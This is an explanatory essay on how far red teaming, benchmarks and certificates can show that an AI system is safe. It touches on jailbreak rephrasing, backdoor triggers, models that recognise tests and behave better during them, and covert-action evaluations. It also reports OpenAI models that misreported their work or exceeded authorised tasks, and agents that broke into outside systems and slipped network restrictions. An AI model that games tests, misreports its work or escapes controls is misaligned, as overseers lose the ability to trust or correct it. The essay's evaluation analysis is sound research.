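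The choice of requests affects the second condition, valid measurement. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests were meant to violate the major providers' usage policies, and models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them on the first attempt. Some of the requests were harmless, so a model could get a bad score for being helpful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chu and colleagues also reported a success rate above 0.80 for political requests to two OpenAI models, and took it as a sign that the models broke OpenAI's own rules. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be plainly allowed in two.

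The judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether each attack succeeded and can make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. The observed rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge catches 90 per cent of the first system's harmful responses and flags 30 per cent of its harmless ones, while the corresponding figures for the second are 76 and 16 per cent. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

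Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which, with a rule-based judge, an attack's success rate was 24 per cent against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent. A buyer looking for the safer of the two models would have chosen Haiku based on the first judge and Sonnet based on the second.

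These examples come from research on older models, so their rates are not evidence about current ones, but the arithmetic applies to any system. Before the pharmacy advertises that its assistant is twice as safe as a rival's, it needs to give both assistants the same requests and the same number of attempts, and measure the judge's errors separately on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting those errors by system and by attack method. They also found that papers often omit how they calculated a success rate, and that readers can seldom correct a faulty comparison afterwards unless someone kept detailed logs.

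### What an unsuccessful campaign is worth

A red teamer who finds no failure has not necessarily wasted her time. How much her result tells the chain depends on how likely she was to succeed if the assistant was unsafe, and how likely she was to succeed even if it was acceptable. Kaur writes these two chances as q₁ and q₀. After n unsuccessful campaigns, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

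This is the formula for clean benchmarks with the two harm rates replaced by the two chances of success. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, each of which halves the odds of elevated risk, and calls the number of bits per campaign the procedure's "discrimination".

If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who started at even odds should put the chance of elevated risk at 10 per cent. The pharmacy would need about 4,400 clean prompts to get as much evidence from a fixed list, with harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Three unsuccessful campaigns would be enough to reach the regulator's ratio of 0.01.

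Suppose instead that the campaign succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable systems, perhaps because the red teamer can get something objectionable out of almost any system. An unsuccessful campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, and provides 0.58 bits of evidence. Five unsuccessful campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one campaign of the first kind.

| Procedure | Success against unsafe systems (q₁) | Success against acceptable systems (q₀) | Evidence if nothing is found | Chance of elevated risk afterwards, starting from 50% |
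|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| One campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |

A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a red team is good at telling safe systems from unsafe ones. An attack success rate against unsafe systems estimates only q₁, which is the same in all four campaign rows. Success is also uninformative when the two chances are close. A successful campaign of the first kind raises the chance of elevated risk from 50 to 90 per cent, while one of the second kind raises it only to about 51. Either success would still prove that the particular failure exists.

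Kaur insists that each campaign counts as one trial in these calculations. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. A second trial means starting again with a different person, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, and carrying nothing over from the first. Counting the hundred messages as a hundred trials would make the evidence look 100 times larger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour.

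All of this depends on knowing q₁, which the red team can measure only by attacking a positive control, a system known to have the fault. Kaur's values of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.1 are illustrative, and real measurements would be much less exact. If a team ran ten campaigns against a control and succeeded in nine, the 95 per cent interval for q₁ would be about 56 to almost 100 per cent. At the bottom of that range, with q₀ still at 10 per cent, an unsuccessful campaign provides about one bit instead of 3.17. Ten campaigns by skilled people are also expensive, which may be part of why laboratories rarely publish q₁.

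The other chance, q₀, is harder to measure because the team would need a system already known to be acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which is cautious because it understates the evidence. The bound need not be tight. If the team can say only that it would succeed against at most half of acceptable systems, an unsuccessful campaign with a q₁ of 90 per cent provides at least 2.3 bits of evidence.

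The control also has to resemble the system under test. If the control's fault is easy to find, q₁ will be high but won't apply to subtler faults. It also won't apply if the tested system behaves differently when it detects a test. So the pharmacy can report a day of red teaming that found no fault as evidence of safety only if it also reports how the same red teamer did when she tested a faulty assistant without knowing it was faulty.

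### What a fix certifies

After the red teamer's report, the developer changes the assistant, and the conversation that led to the dangerous dose now ends in a refusal. The chain can claim that this conversation no longer produces that answer if the developer has rerun it enough times. Ten clean reruns are convincing if the original failure appeared in half of all attempts, but the developer needs about 149 if it appeared in 2 per cent.

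Whether the repair covers similar conversations depends on what the developer changed. Correcting a wrong entry in the medicines data may remove the error however a customer phrases the question. Training the model to refuse one wording may work for far fewer phrasings. Kaur distinguishes refusing specific wordings from avoiding the harm itself, and notes that published attacks have got past refusals by changing the tense, the language or the supposed role of the speaker.

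The developer can check for this by asking someone to write several dozen variants of the conversation and hiding half of them from the engineers who make the repair. If the assistant doesn't fail on any of the hidden variants, the developer can put an upper bound on its failure rate for that family of conversations, but can't conclude anything about other drugs or other ways of misleading the assistant.

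A broader claim requires a new search, with the unrepaired assistant as a positive control. Red teamers who have not seen the report can attack both versions without knowing which is which. If they usually find the dangerous dose in the old version and never in the new one, the developer has good evidence that the repair worked against people who were not following the original script. If they seldom find it in the old version either, their failure to find it in the new one is weak evidence that the repair worked. Even a good result covers only faults like the known one, because the control measures only how well the search detects that fault.

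### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

A failure found in testing can justify a decision not to release a model, even when nobody knows how often users would encounter it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back with users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

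Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. This improvement made the problem harder to fix, because a model that pushes through obstacles finishes more work but also has more chances to exceed its authority. Jain described balancing the two as difficult. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

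To withhold the model, OpenAI needed to show only that it failed to meet one important requirement. Releasing it would have meant claiming that it met all of them, even under untested conditions. A false alarm would have cost OpenAI some months of sales, while a missed fault would have reached everyone who used the model in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. An unfavourable result is also easier to believe when the developer loses money by announcing it.

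The decision is a weaker basis for comparing models. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper did not identify them. Readers could not tell whether the tests and the judge treated both models alike. OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month and had described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Readers also learned little about GPT-6 Astra, because it could have scored better than a model that failed and still not have passed.

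Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this model and a second one called Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of them similar to this. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much of the withheld model's problem remained.

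According to the same summary, OpenAI observed that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse and adjusted the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. A customer can learn from this that OpenAI found a weakness and responded to it. To rely on the response, the customer would also need to know what OpenAI tested afterwards and whether anyone searched again for attacks that the adjustment was not designed to stop.

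### Failures outside the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teaming is too narrow. In military planning, the purpose of red teaming was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan before anyone carried it out. They object that AI companies mostly attack a finished model, and so overlook failures that arise from how people use the model, the organisation that runs it and the other systems connected to it.

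They propose red teaming at two levels. The micro level is the familiar attack on the model. The macro level covers the system's whole life in seven stages, from inception to retirement, and involves lawyers, managers and specialists in the field as well as engineers. At the pharmacy, a macro-level team would start by asking whether an assistant should answer questions about doses at all. It would also ask who updates the medicines data when a manufacturer changes a recommendation, and whether the pharmacists have time to answer the customers the assistant refers to them, which testers could not learn by sending messages to the assistant.

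Friedler and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after a large public red-teaming event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, Friedler's group argued that red teaming cannot effectively assess or reduce the harms that arise once people use AI in social settings.

Part of this objection has a good reply, because a test's narrowness makes it easier to certify. An attack on a model produces a transcript that others can rerun and check, and with a positive control even an unsuccessful attack has a calculable value as evidence. A macro-level review produces judgements, so two competent teams may list different concerns, and a team that finds none cannot bound what it missed. Majumdar and colleagues keep narrow tests in their own scheme, and their objection has most force against the claims that companies base on such tests. If the pharmacy advertises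 its service as "red-teamed" when the red teamer examined only the assistant, customers will assume that someone examined the rest of the service.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 show how closely the two kinds of failure can be connected. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company spent the pause working on isolation and network controls, wider monitoring and stronger alignment training. Only the alignment training changes the model. In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, as Digital Trends reported, and OpenAI stopped that training run too. Red teamers who attacked the model alone could not have discovered this gap, though they might have discovered that the model would look for one.

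## From test inputs to real use

The pharmacy's bound of 0.57 per cent applies to prompts like the 520 its tester used, but customers ask other things. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose whenever someone states a child's weight in pounds. None of the 520 prompts does this, so the tester finds no dangerous answers. If a third of customers' questions do, a third of the assistant's answers are dangerous despite the test result.

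Kaur gives the general form of this example, in which a system fails on every input in some region A and on no others. The testers may have drawn almost none of their inputs from A, while almost all the inputs in use come from it. A clean run therefore limits the harm rate on the test distribution Q, but on its own it puts no limit on the rate under the deployment distribution P. To limit that rate, the chain needs a linking assumption about how Q and P are related, one that rules out a region like A being rare under Q but common under P.

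People who evaluate the largest models have the same difficulty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very hard to make sure results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. One extreme case is a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

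### Two assumptions that restore a bound

Write u for the bound on Q, here 0.57 per cent. Suppose first that no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing. Each harmful input then adds at most w times as much to the harm rate in use as it adds to the rate in testing. Summing over all inputs gives

harm rate in use ≤ w × harm rate in testing ≤ w × u

With w = 10, the pharmacy's bound is 5.7 per cent. A w of 10 could arise if questions about children's doses made up 5 per cent of the test prompts and half of what customers ask. In the worst case, all the assistant's failures are on those questions. It could then get 11.5 per cent of them wrong, which is 0.57 per cent of the test prompts and 5.7 per cent of customers' questions.

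The chain could get back to 0.57 per cent by running about 5,200 clean prompts with the same mix. Changing the mix would take fewer prompts. If half of the original 520 prompts had been about children's doses, and the other half had matched the rest of customers' questions, w would have been 1.

The value of w depends on the kind of question the tester neglected most. Once w reaches 174, the bound is 100 per cent, so the clean result provides no evidence about real use. If the tester left out a kind of question that customers ask, w is infinite.

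This assumption can't apply to exact wordings, because customers seldom type the tester's sentences. The chain has to rely on types of question instead, and on the substantial assumption that within each type the assistant fails as often on the tester's wording as on the customers'. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding by Stanovsky and colleagues that small changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent.

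The other assumption allows for questions the tester missed. Suppose the tests represent a share c of use, and nobody knows anything about the rest. The cautious course is to count every answer in the rest as harmful, so that

harm rate in use ≤ c × u + (1 − c)

When c = 0.9, the bound is about 10.5 per cent. Ten of those percentage points come from the untested tenth of use, so the bound would stay above 10 per cent even if a million test prompts produced no failures. To get the bound below 1 per cent with 520 prompts, the tests would have to represent 99.6 per cent of use.

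| Linking assumption | Bound on harm in use after 520 clean prompts | After 52,000 clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests match use (w = 1) | 0.57% | 0.006% |
| w = 10 | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| w = 100 | 57% | 0.58% |
| c = 0.99 | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| c = 0.9 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| c = 0.5 | 50.3% | 50.0% |

More testing compensates for a lopsided mix of test questions but does almost nothing about questions missing from the test. The chain can also reduce the share of untested questions the assistant answers by having it pass unfamiliar ones to a pharmacist. If it passes on four out of five untested questions, those it still answers make up only 2 per cent of all questions, and the bound falls from 10.5 to about 2.5 per cent. The chain would then have to test how reliably the assistant passes questions on.

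It would also have to justify its value of c by looking at what customers ask. Suppose a pharmacist reads 300 questions picked at random from the chain's records, and all of them belong to types in the test. By the rule of three, untested types could still make up 1 per cent of use, so c is at least 0.99 and the bound on harm is 1.6 per cent. Because each of the two estimates has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, the combined bound holds with only 90 per cent confidence. A chain can't estimate c this way before it launches its assistant, because it has no records of what people ask it.

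### Benchmark prompts and ordinary questions

Kaur measured how closely the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, resemble 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur compared the texts by their words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, and then by their meaning, using a small neural network that places similar sentences close together. When compared by words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. When compared by meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

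So the benchmarks are not a random sample of ordinary use. The measurement doesn't give a value for w or c, because similarity between texts doesn't show how common a type of question is or whether the system fails on it. Two prompts with no words in common can trigger the same fault. A varied collection of questions will also have a low average similarity to almost any set of prompts.

Kaur reports that two measures of distance between whole collections confirm the separation. But on these measures AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that adding a second benchmark doesn't help locate real use. The figures are also a reason to be careful with the distances, since one would expect two sets of harmful requests to be closer to each other than to everyday conversation.

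A more important limit, which Kaur acknowledges, is that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic. A deployed system also receives requests from people who want to misuse it and from determined attackers, some of whom disguise their requests through role-play, codes or other languages. AdvBench could be similar to these requests even if it is far from ordinary questions, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether it is, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

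The pharmacy chain therefore needs to make separate claims about different kinds of message. Suppose that 2 per cent of customers' messages are harmful requests like the 520 prompts. If the chain treats the test as evidence about all its customers' messages, c is 0.02 and the bound is 98 per cent. It would do better to claim a bound of 0.57 per cent for harmful requests alone, state that it has no result for ordinary questions about medicines, and write a second test for those.

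A bound of this kind is harder to apply to attackers because they choose inputs based on the system's weaknesses. Once an attacker finds region A and posts it on a forum, A becomes a larger part of P, and the chain's estimate of w is out of date.

### A certificate for a stated set of inputs

Levy and Perl propose a certificate in which a public authority, rather than the developer, sets the requirements before testing begins. In the first stage, the authority sets δ, the highest failure probability it will accept, and ε, the domain of inputs over which the system must stay within that limit. The domain might include expected variations in phrasing or a given amount of sensor noise. In the second stage, the developer or an outside body computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ.

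They compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some drivers will die while obeying it. Engineering alone can't determine either number. The arrangement puts the linking assumption in writing, where others can dispute it. The assumption remains, though, because the authority may choose a domain that differs from real use.

The second stage uses two existing methods for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. In RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a tester makes many randomly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, changing each copy by at most ε. For each copy, the tester records the network's highest confidence in any wrong category. The Anderson-Darling test then checks whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, the tester rescales them with the Box-Cox transformation and checks again.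 Once the fit is acceptable, the tester uses the curve to calculate how often a random alteration would push the confidence in a wrong category above a set threshold.

gRoMA extends this to a whole category. The tester draws a random sample of inputs from the category, applies RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, supplies a margin of error. Neither method needs access to the inside of the network, so an outside body could repeat the test without the developer's files.

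The normal curve lets the tester estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe, but it is the weakest part of the method. A one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of a thousand samples will usually lie a little over three. A good fit over the sampled range is weak evidence that the curve still holds at twice that distance.

Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of exact calculations on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. For language models with random typing errors in their input, the confidences often failed the test for normality even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close. In an exhaustive check, RoMA estimated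 that 94.44 and 93.94 per cent of alterations were harmless, against true values of 94.61 and 93.84. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of about 6 per cent, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

When the confidences are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest two alternatives. The tester can check every possible input, which is feasible only for small domains, or narrow the domain until they are, for example by testing substitutions of words close in meaning instead of typing errors. Narrowing the domain makes the calculation valid again, but customers will still make typing errors, so the certificate covers a smaller share of use. Levy and Perl do at least require the certificate to state what it leaves out.

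Their demonstration concerns an automatic emergency braking system. The authority borrows aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among glare, damage to the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each disturbance i has a weight ωᵢ for how often cars meet it, and the weighted failure probabilities must satisfy

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

The weights are a linking assumption, since they describe the mix of conditions on the road. The tester would then disturb images of pedestrians and apply gRoMA. Levy and Perl describe this as a proof of concept. They give no measured failure rate for any braking network and leave certifying a real system to future work.

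That work would require an impractical number of images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence requires ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) images, or about 2.3 billion billion, even if the network scores perfectly. A thousand images give a margin of nearly 5 percentage points. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but they present the required sample size as something a developer can plan for. The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and the test result is per altered image. A camera taking 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour.

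The certificate also leaves out some failures that matter on the road. Because gRoMA uses only images that the network classified correctly, the result covers pedestrians the network misses because of glare or noise, but not those it misses on a clear day. Levy and Perl deliberately exclude attackers, following aviation's practice of treating failures as random events. They also exclude inputs outside the domain, and propose a monitor that detects when conditions fall outside it and triggers a safe manoeuvre. The monitor would need separate evidence that it works.

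An authority could adopt the first stage without the second. A pharmacy regulator might set a limit of 0.1 per cent for harmful answers and publish each question type's share of real use. A tester could then draw 2,995 prompts in those proportions and count the harmful answers, without using a bell curve.

### Repeating the procedure in each deployment

The experiments in *Institutional Red-Teaming* give good reason for its requirement that operators rerun the certification in each deployment. They use a game in which three AI agents each decide how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short, the game eliminates one agent, chosen by a rule. Elimination stands in for shutting an agent down or limiting its resources. The experiments cover seven models, five rules, and 228 combinations of resources and targets.

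The rule that eliminates the richest agent was the safest of the five for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 9 per cent of agents eliminated. It was the least safe for four other models, with averages from 22 to 58 per cent. An operator who chose the rule from Gemini's results and then used it with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have picked the least safe rule for that model.

A result from a short test may also not hold in longer use. With GPT-5.1 and a rule that eliminates the poorest agent, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81 per cent of one-round games when the instructions included a sentence naming it as the target. Removing that sentence cut the figure to 22 per cent. But in three-round games without the sentence, the figure was 65 per cent, because the agents worked out the rule by watching whom the game eliminated. A one-round test alone would have greatly overstated how well removing the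 sentence works as a safeguard.

To certify a rule, an operator first sets limits on how often the group may collapse and how often it may sacrifice its weakest member. The operator then runs trials with its own agents and resources, rejects any rule that exceeds a limit, and records the remaining risks and what to monitor. The paper lists the difference between the trial environment and the live deployment as one of the things that could defeat the safety argument.

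Each deployment also needs its own set of clean tests. The benchmark ran four to six games for each combination of context, rule and model, which is reasonable for averages over 228 contexts. But six clean games in one context would let an operator put an upper bound of only 39 per cent on the failure rate. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variance, so operators of multi-agent systems may need more trials than this.

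### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have already faced this problem with a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's documentation gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

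*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan. The study looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores, calculated every 15 minutes, with which patients developed sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and at an alert threshold of 6 the model missed 1,709 of them (67 per cent). But it raised alerts for 6,971 stays, of which only about 12 per cent involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

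The two evaluations differed in how they defined the onset of sepsis as well as in their patients, so the change of hospital doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of onset, based on billing codes alone. Even so, the first model's results varied widely elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

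In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it across 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the results supported the vendor's figures, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. The second version performed better than the first at every site.

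The alert threshold didn't transfer as well. To catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the analysis, one system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged encounters involved sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms, even though the AUC looked good at both hospitals.

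The analysis also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores that early. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60 per cent of the others means catching about 42 per cent of the total. The same problem arises when a test represents only part of a system's use.

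The model was already live, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial that avoided this problem at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. The second version of the model, trained on local records, scored patients in 198,494 encounters, but clinicians never saw the scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

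The mix of patients mattered at least as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. Under the definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure would have misled a hospital that wanted the model for its admitted patients.

The pharmacy could run a silent trial too. For a month before launch, its pharmacists would answer customers' questions as usual while the assistant drafted replies that no customer saw. If the pharmacists then checked 520 randomly chosen drafts and found none harmful, the bound of 0.57 per cent would apply to the questions customers asked that month, with no need to estimate w or c. The bound wouldn't cover follow-up questions, because customers who never see the assistant's answers can't reply to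 them.

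## Behaviour that testing may not reveal

A system can pass a test because the inputs that make it fail rarely came up, as with the customers who give a child's weight in pounds. It can also pass because it recognises the test and behaves differently. In both cases, the trigger for the behaviour is rare in testing and common in use, so the same mathematics limits what a tester can learn.

### Rare triggers

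Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, describes an unsafe model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input contains a trigger. The share of inputs that contain the trigger is ε in testing and δ in deployment. The loss gap L is the difference in average harm between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, looks only at the outputs, and estimates the average harm in use. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, safe or unsafe, the expected error of any such estimate is at least

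(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

The second factor is the chance that none of the m tests includes the trigger. In that case, the tester gets the same results from both models, so no single estimate can be close to the truth for both.

Suppose that one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, that half of inputs in real use do, and that L is 1, so the unsafe model always does harm when triggered and never otherwise. Its harm rate in use is 0.5. After 10,000 tests there is still a 90 per cent chance that the tester has not seen the trigger, and the expected error is at least 0.11, which is a conservative lower bound. A tester who has not seen the trigger and guesses a harm rate of 0.25 will be off by 0.25 whether the model is safe or unsafe.

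| Tests | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

About 300,000 tests are therefore enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, provided the scorer recognises it. In the abstract, Srivastava calls black-box evaluation unreliable as long as mε, the expected number of triggers in the test, is below some constant. The size of that constant matters a lot, because a tester who can expect three triggers will probably find at least one.

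An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers, as a red teamer does. Srivastava's bound for this tester is

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

The proof scatters the triggers at random among all possible inputs. Earlier answers therefore don't help the tester choose the next input, and m attempts find a trigger with a probability of at most mε, or 10 per cent in the example. But random scattering also makes triggers, on average, as rare in use as in testing, which is why the formula has ε where the passive one has δ. In the example the minimum error is about two in a million, which is too small to be a practical concern.

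So the theorem doesn't show that a skilled red teamer would miss a trigger that half of all customers set off. Srivastava gets a large error against an adaptive tester only by assuming that whoever controls the deployment holds a secret key, which describes deliberate sabotage rather than an accident of training. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, no tester without the key could find the trigger in a feasible time.

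### What passing a test identifies

Running the same tests more often may not help either. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers every way a model might behave across all possible conversations, including behaving differently when it sees signs of being tested. Two patterns of behaviour are indistinguishable under a set of tests if every possible set of results is as likely under one pattern as under the other. If two patterns agree on every tested conversation but differ elsewhere, no rule based on the results can tell them apart. A pass therefore shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that would all have passed.

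Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with three agents that must cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Guardrails mark the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. The first agent always avoids the lava, the second depends on the guardrails and fails without them, and the third takes a risky shortcut whenever they are sparse. All three pass the test, so the results can't show which agent is safe, which is fragile and which exploits the difference between testing and deployment.

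The theorem owes much of its force to the assumption that two such patterns exist, and few people would have doubted that untested behaviour can vary. Santos-Grueiro also derives a more practical result. A model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that what it sees carries information about whether it is in a test. If I is the amount of that information (the mutual information, in natural units), the probability of any given behaviour can differ between tests and use by at most

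√(2I)

If tests and real use are equally common, and the signs available to the model correctly identify the setting 60 per cent of the time in each, then I is about 0.02 and the limit is 20 percentage points. If the signs are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 86 points, which rules out very little. Making tests hard to recognise therefore limits how far their results can mislead, whatever the model's aims.

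Neither paper is evidence that any particular model hides anything. Srivastava constructs worst cases and says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. Santos-Grueiro likewise calls the theorem a conditional limit and doesn't claim to detect deceptive intent. In Kaur's terms, a clean result that both kinds of model would produce has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change how suspicious a reader is. How suspicious to be before the test is an empirical question.

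### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that someone is testing it. One way to measure it is to question models about transcripts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The chance that a model scored a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest from each company did best.

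Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody had checked. The figures also depend on the method. Using one fixed set of questions for all models understated awareness by up to 0.08, and 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which company's model wrote them.

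A model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so counting the times it mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises one. Apollo Research, which looks for covert misbehaviour in AI models, counted these mentions with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They built 26 evaluations for covert actions and trained two OpenAI models against one type of covert action. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. Mentions of being tested also rose, from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent for o4-mini, and the researchers think this awareness probably explains part of the improvement.

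They found a much larger rise, from 2 to 20.6 per cent, in an experimental OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities. Developers may therefore increase evaluation awareness without intending to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models also rose, from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

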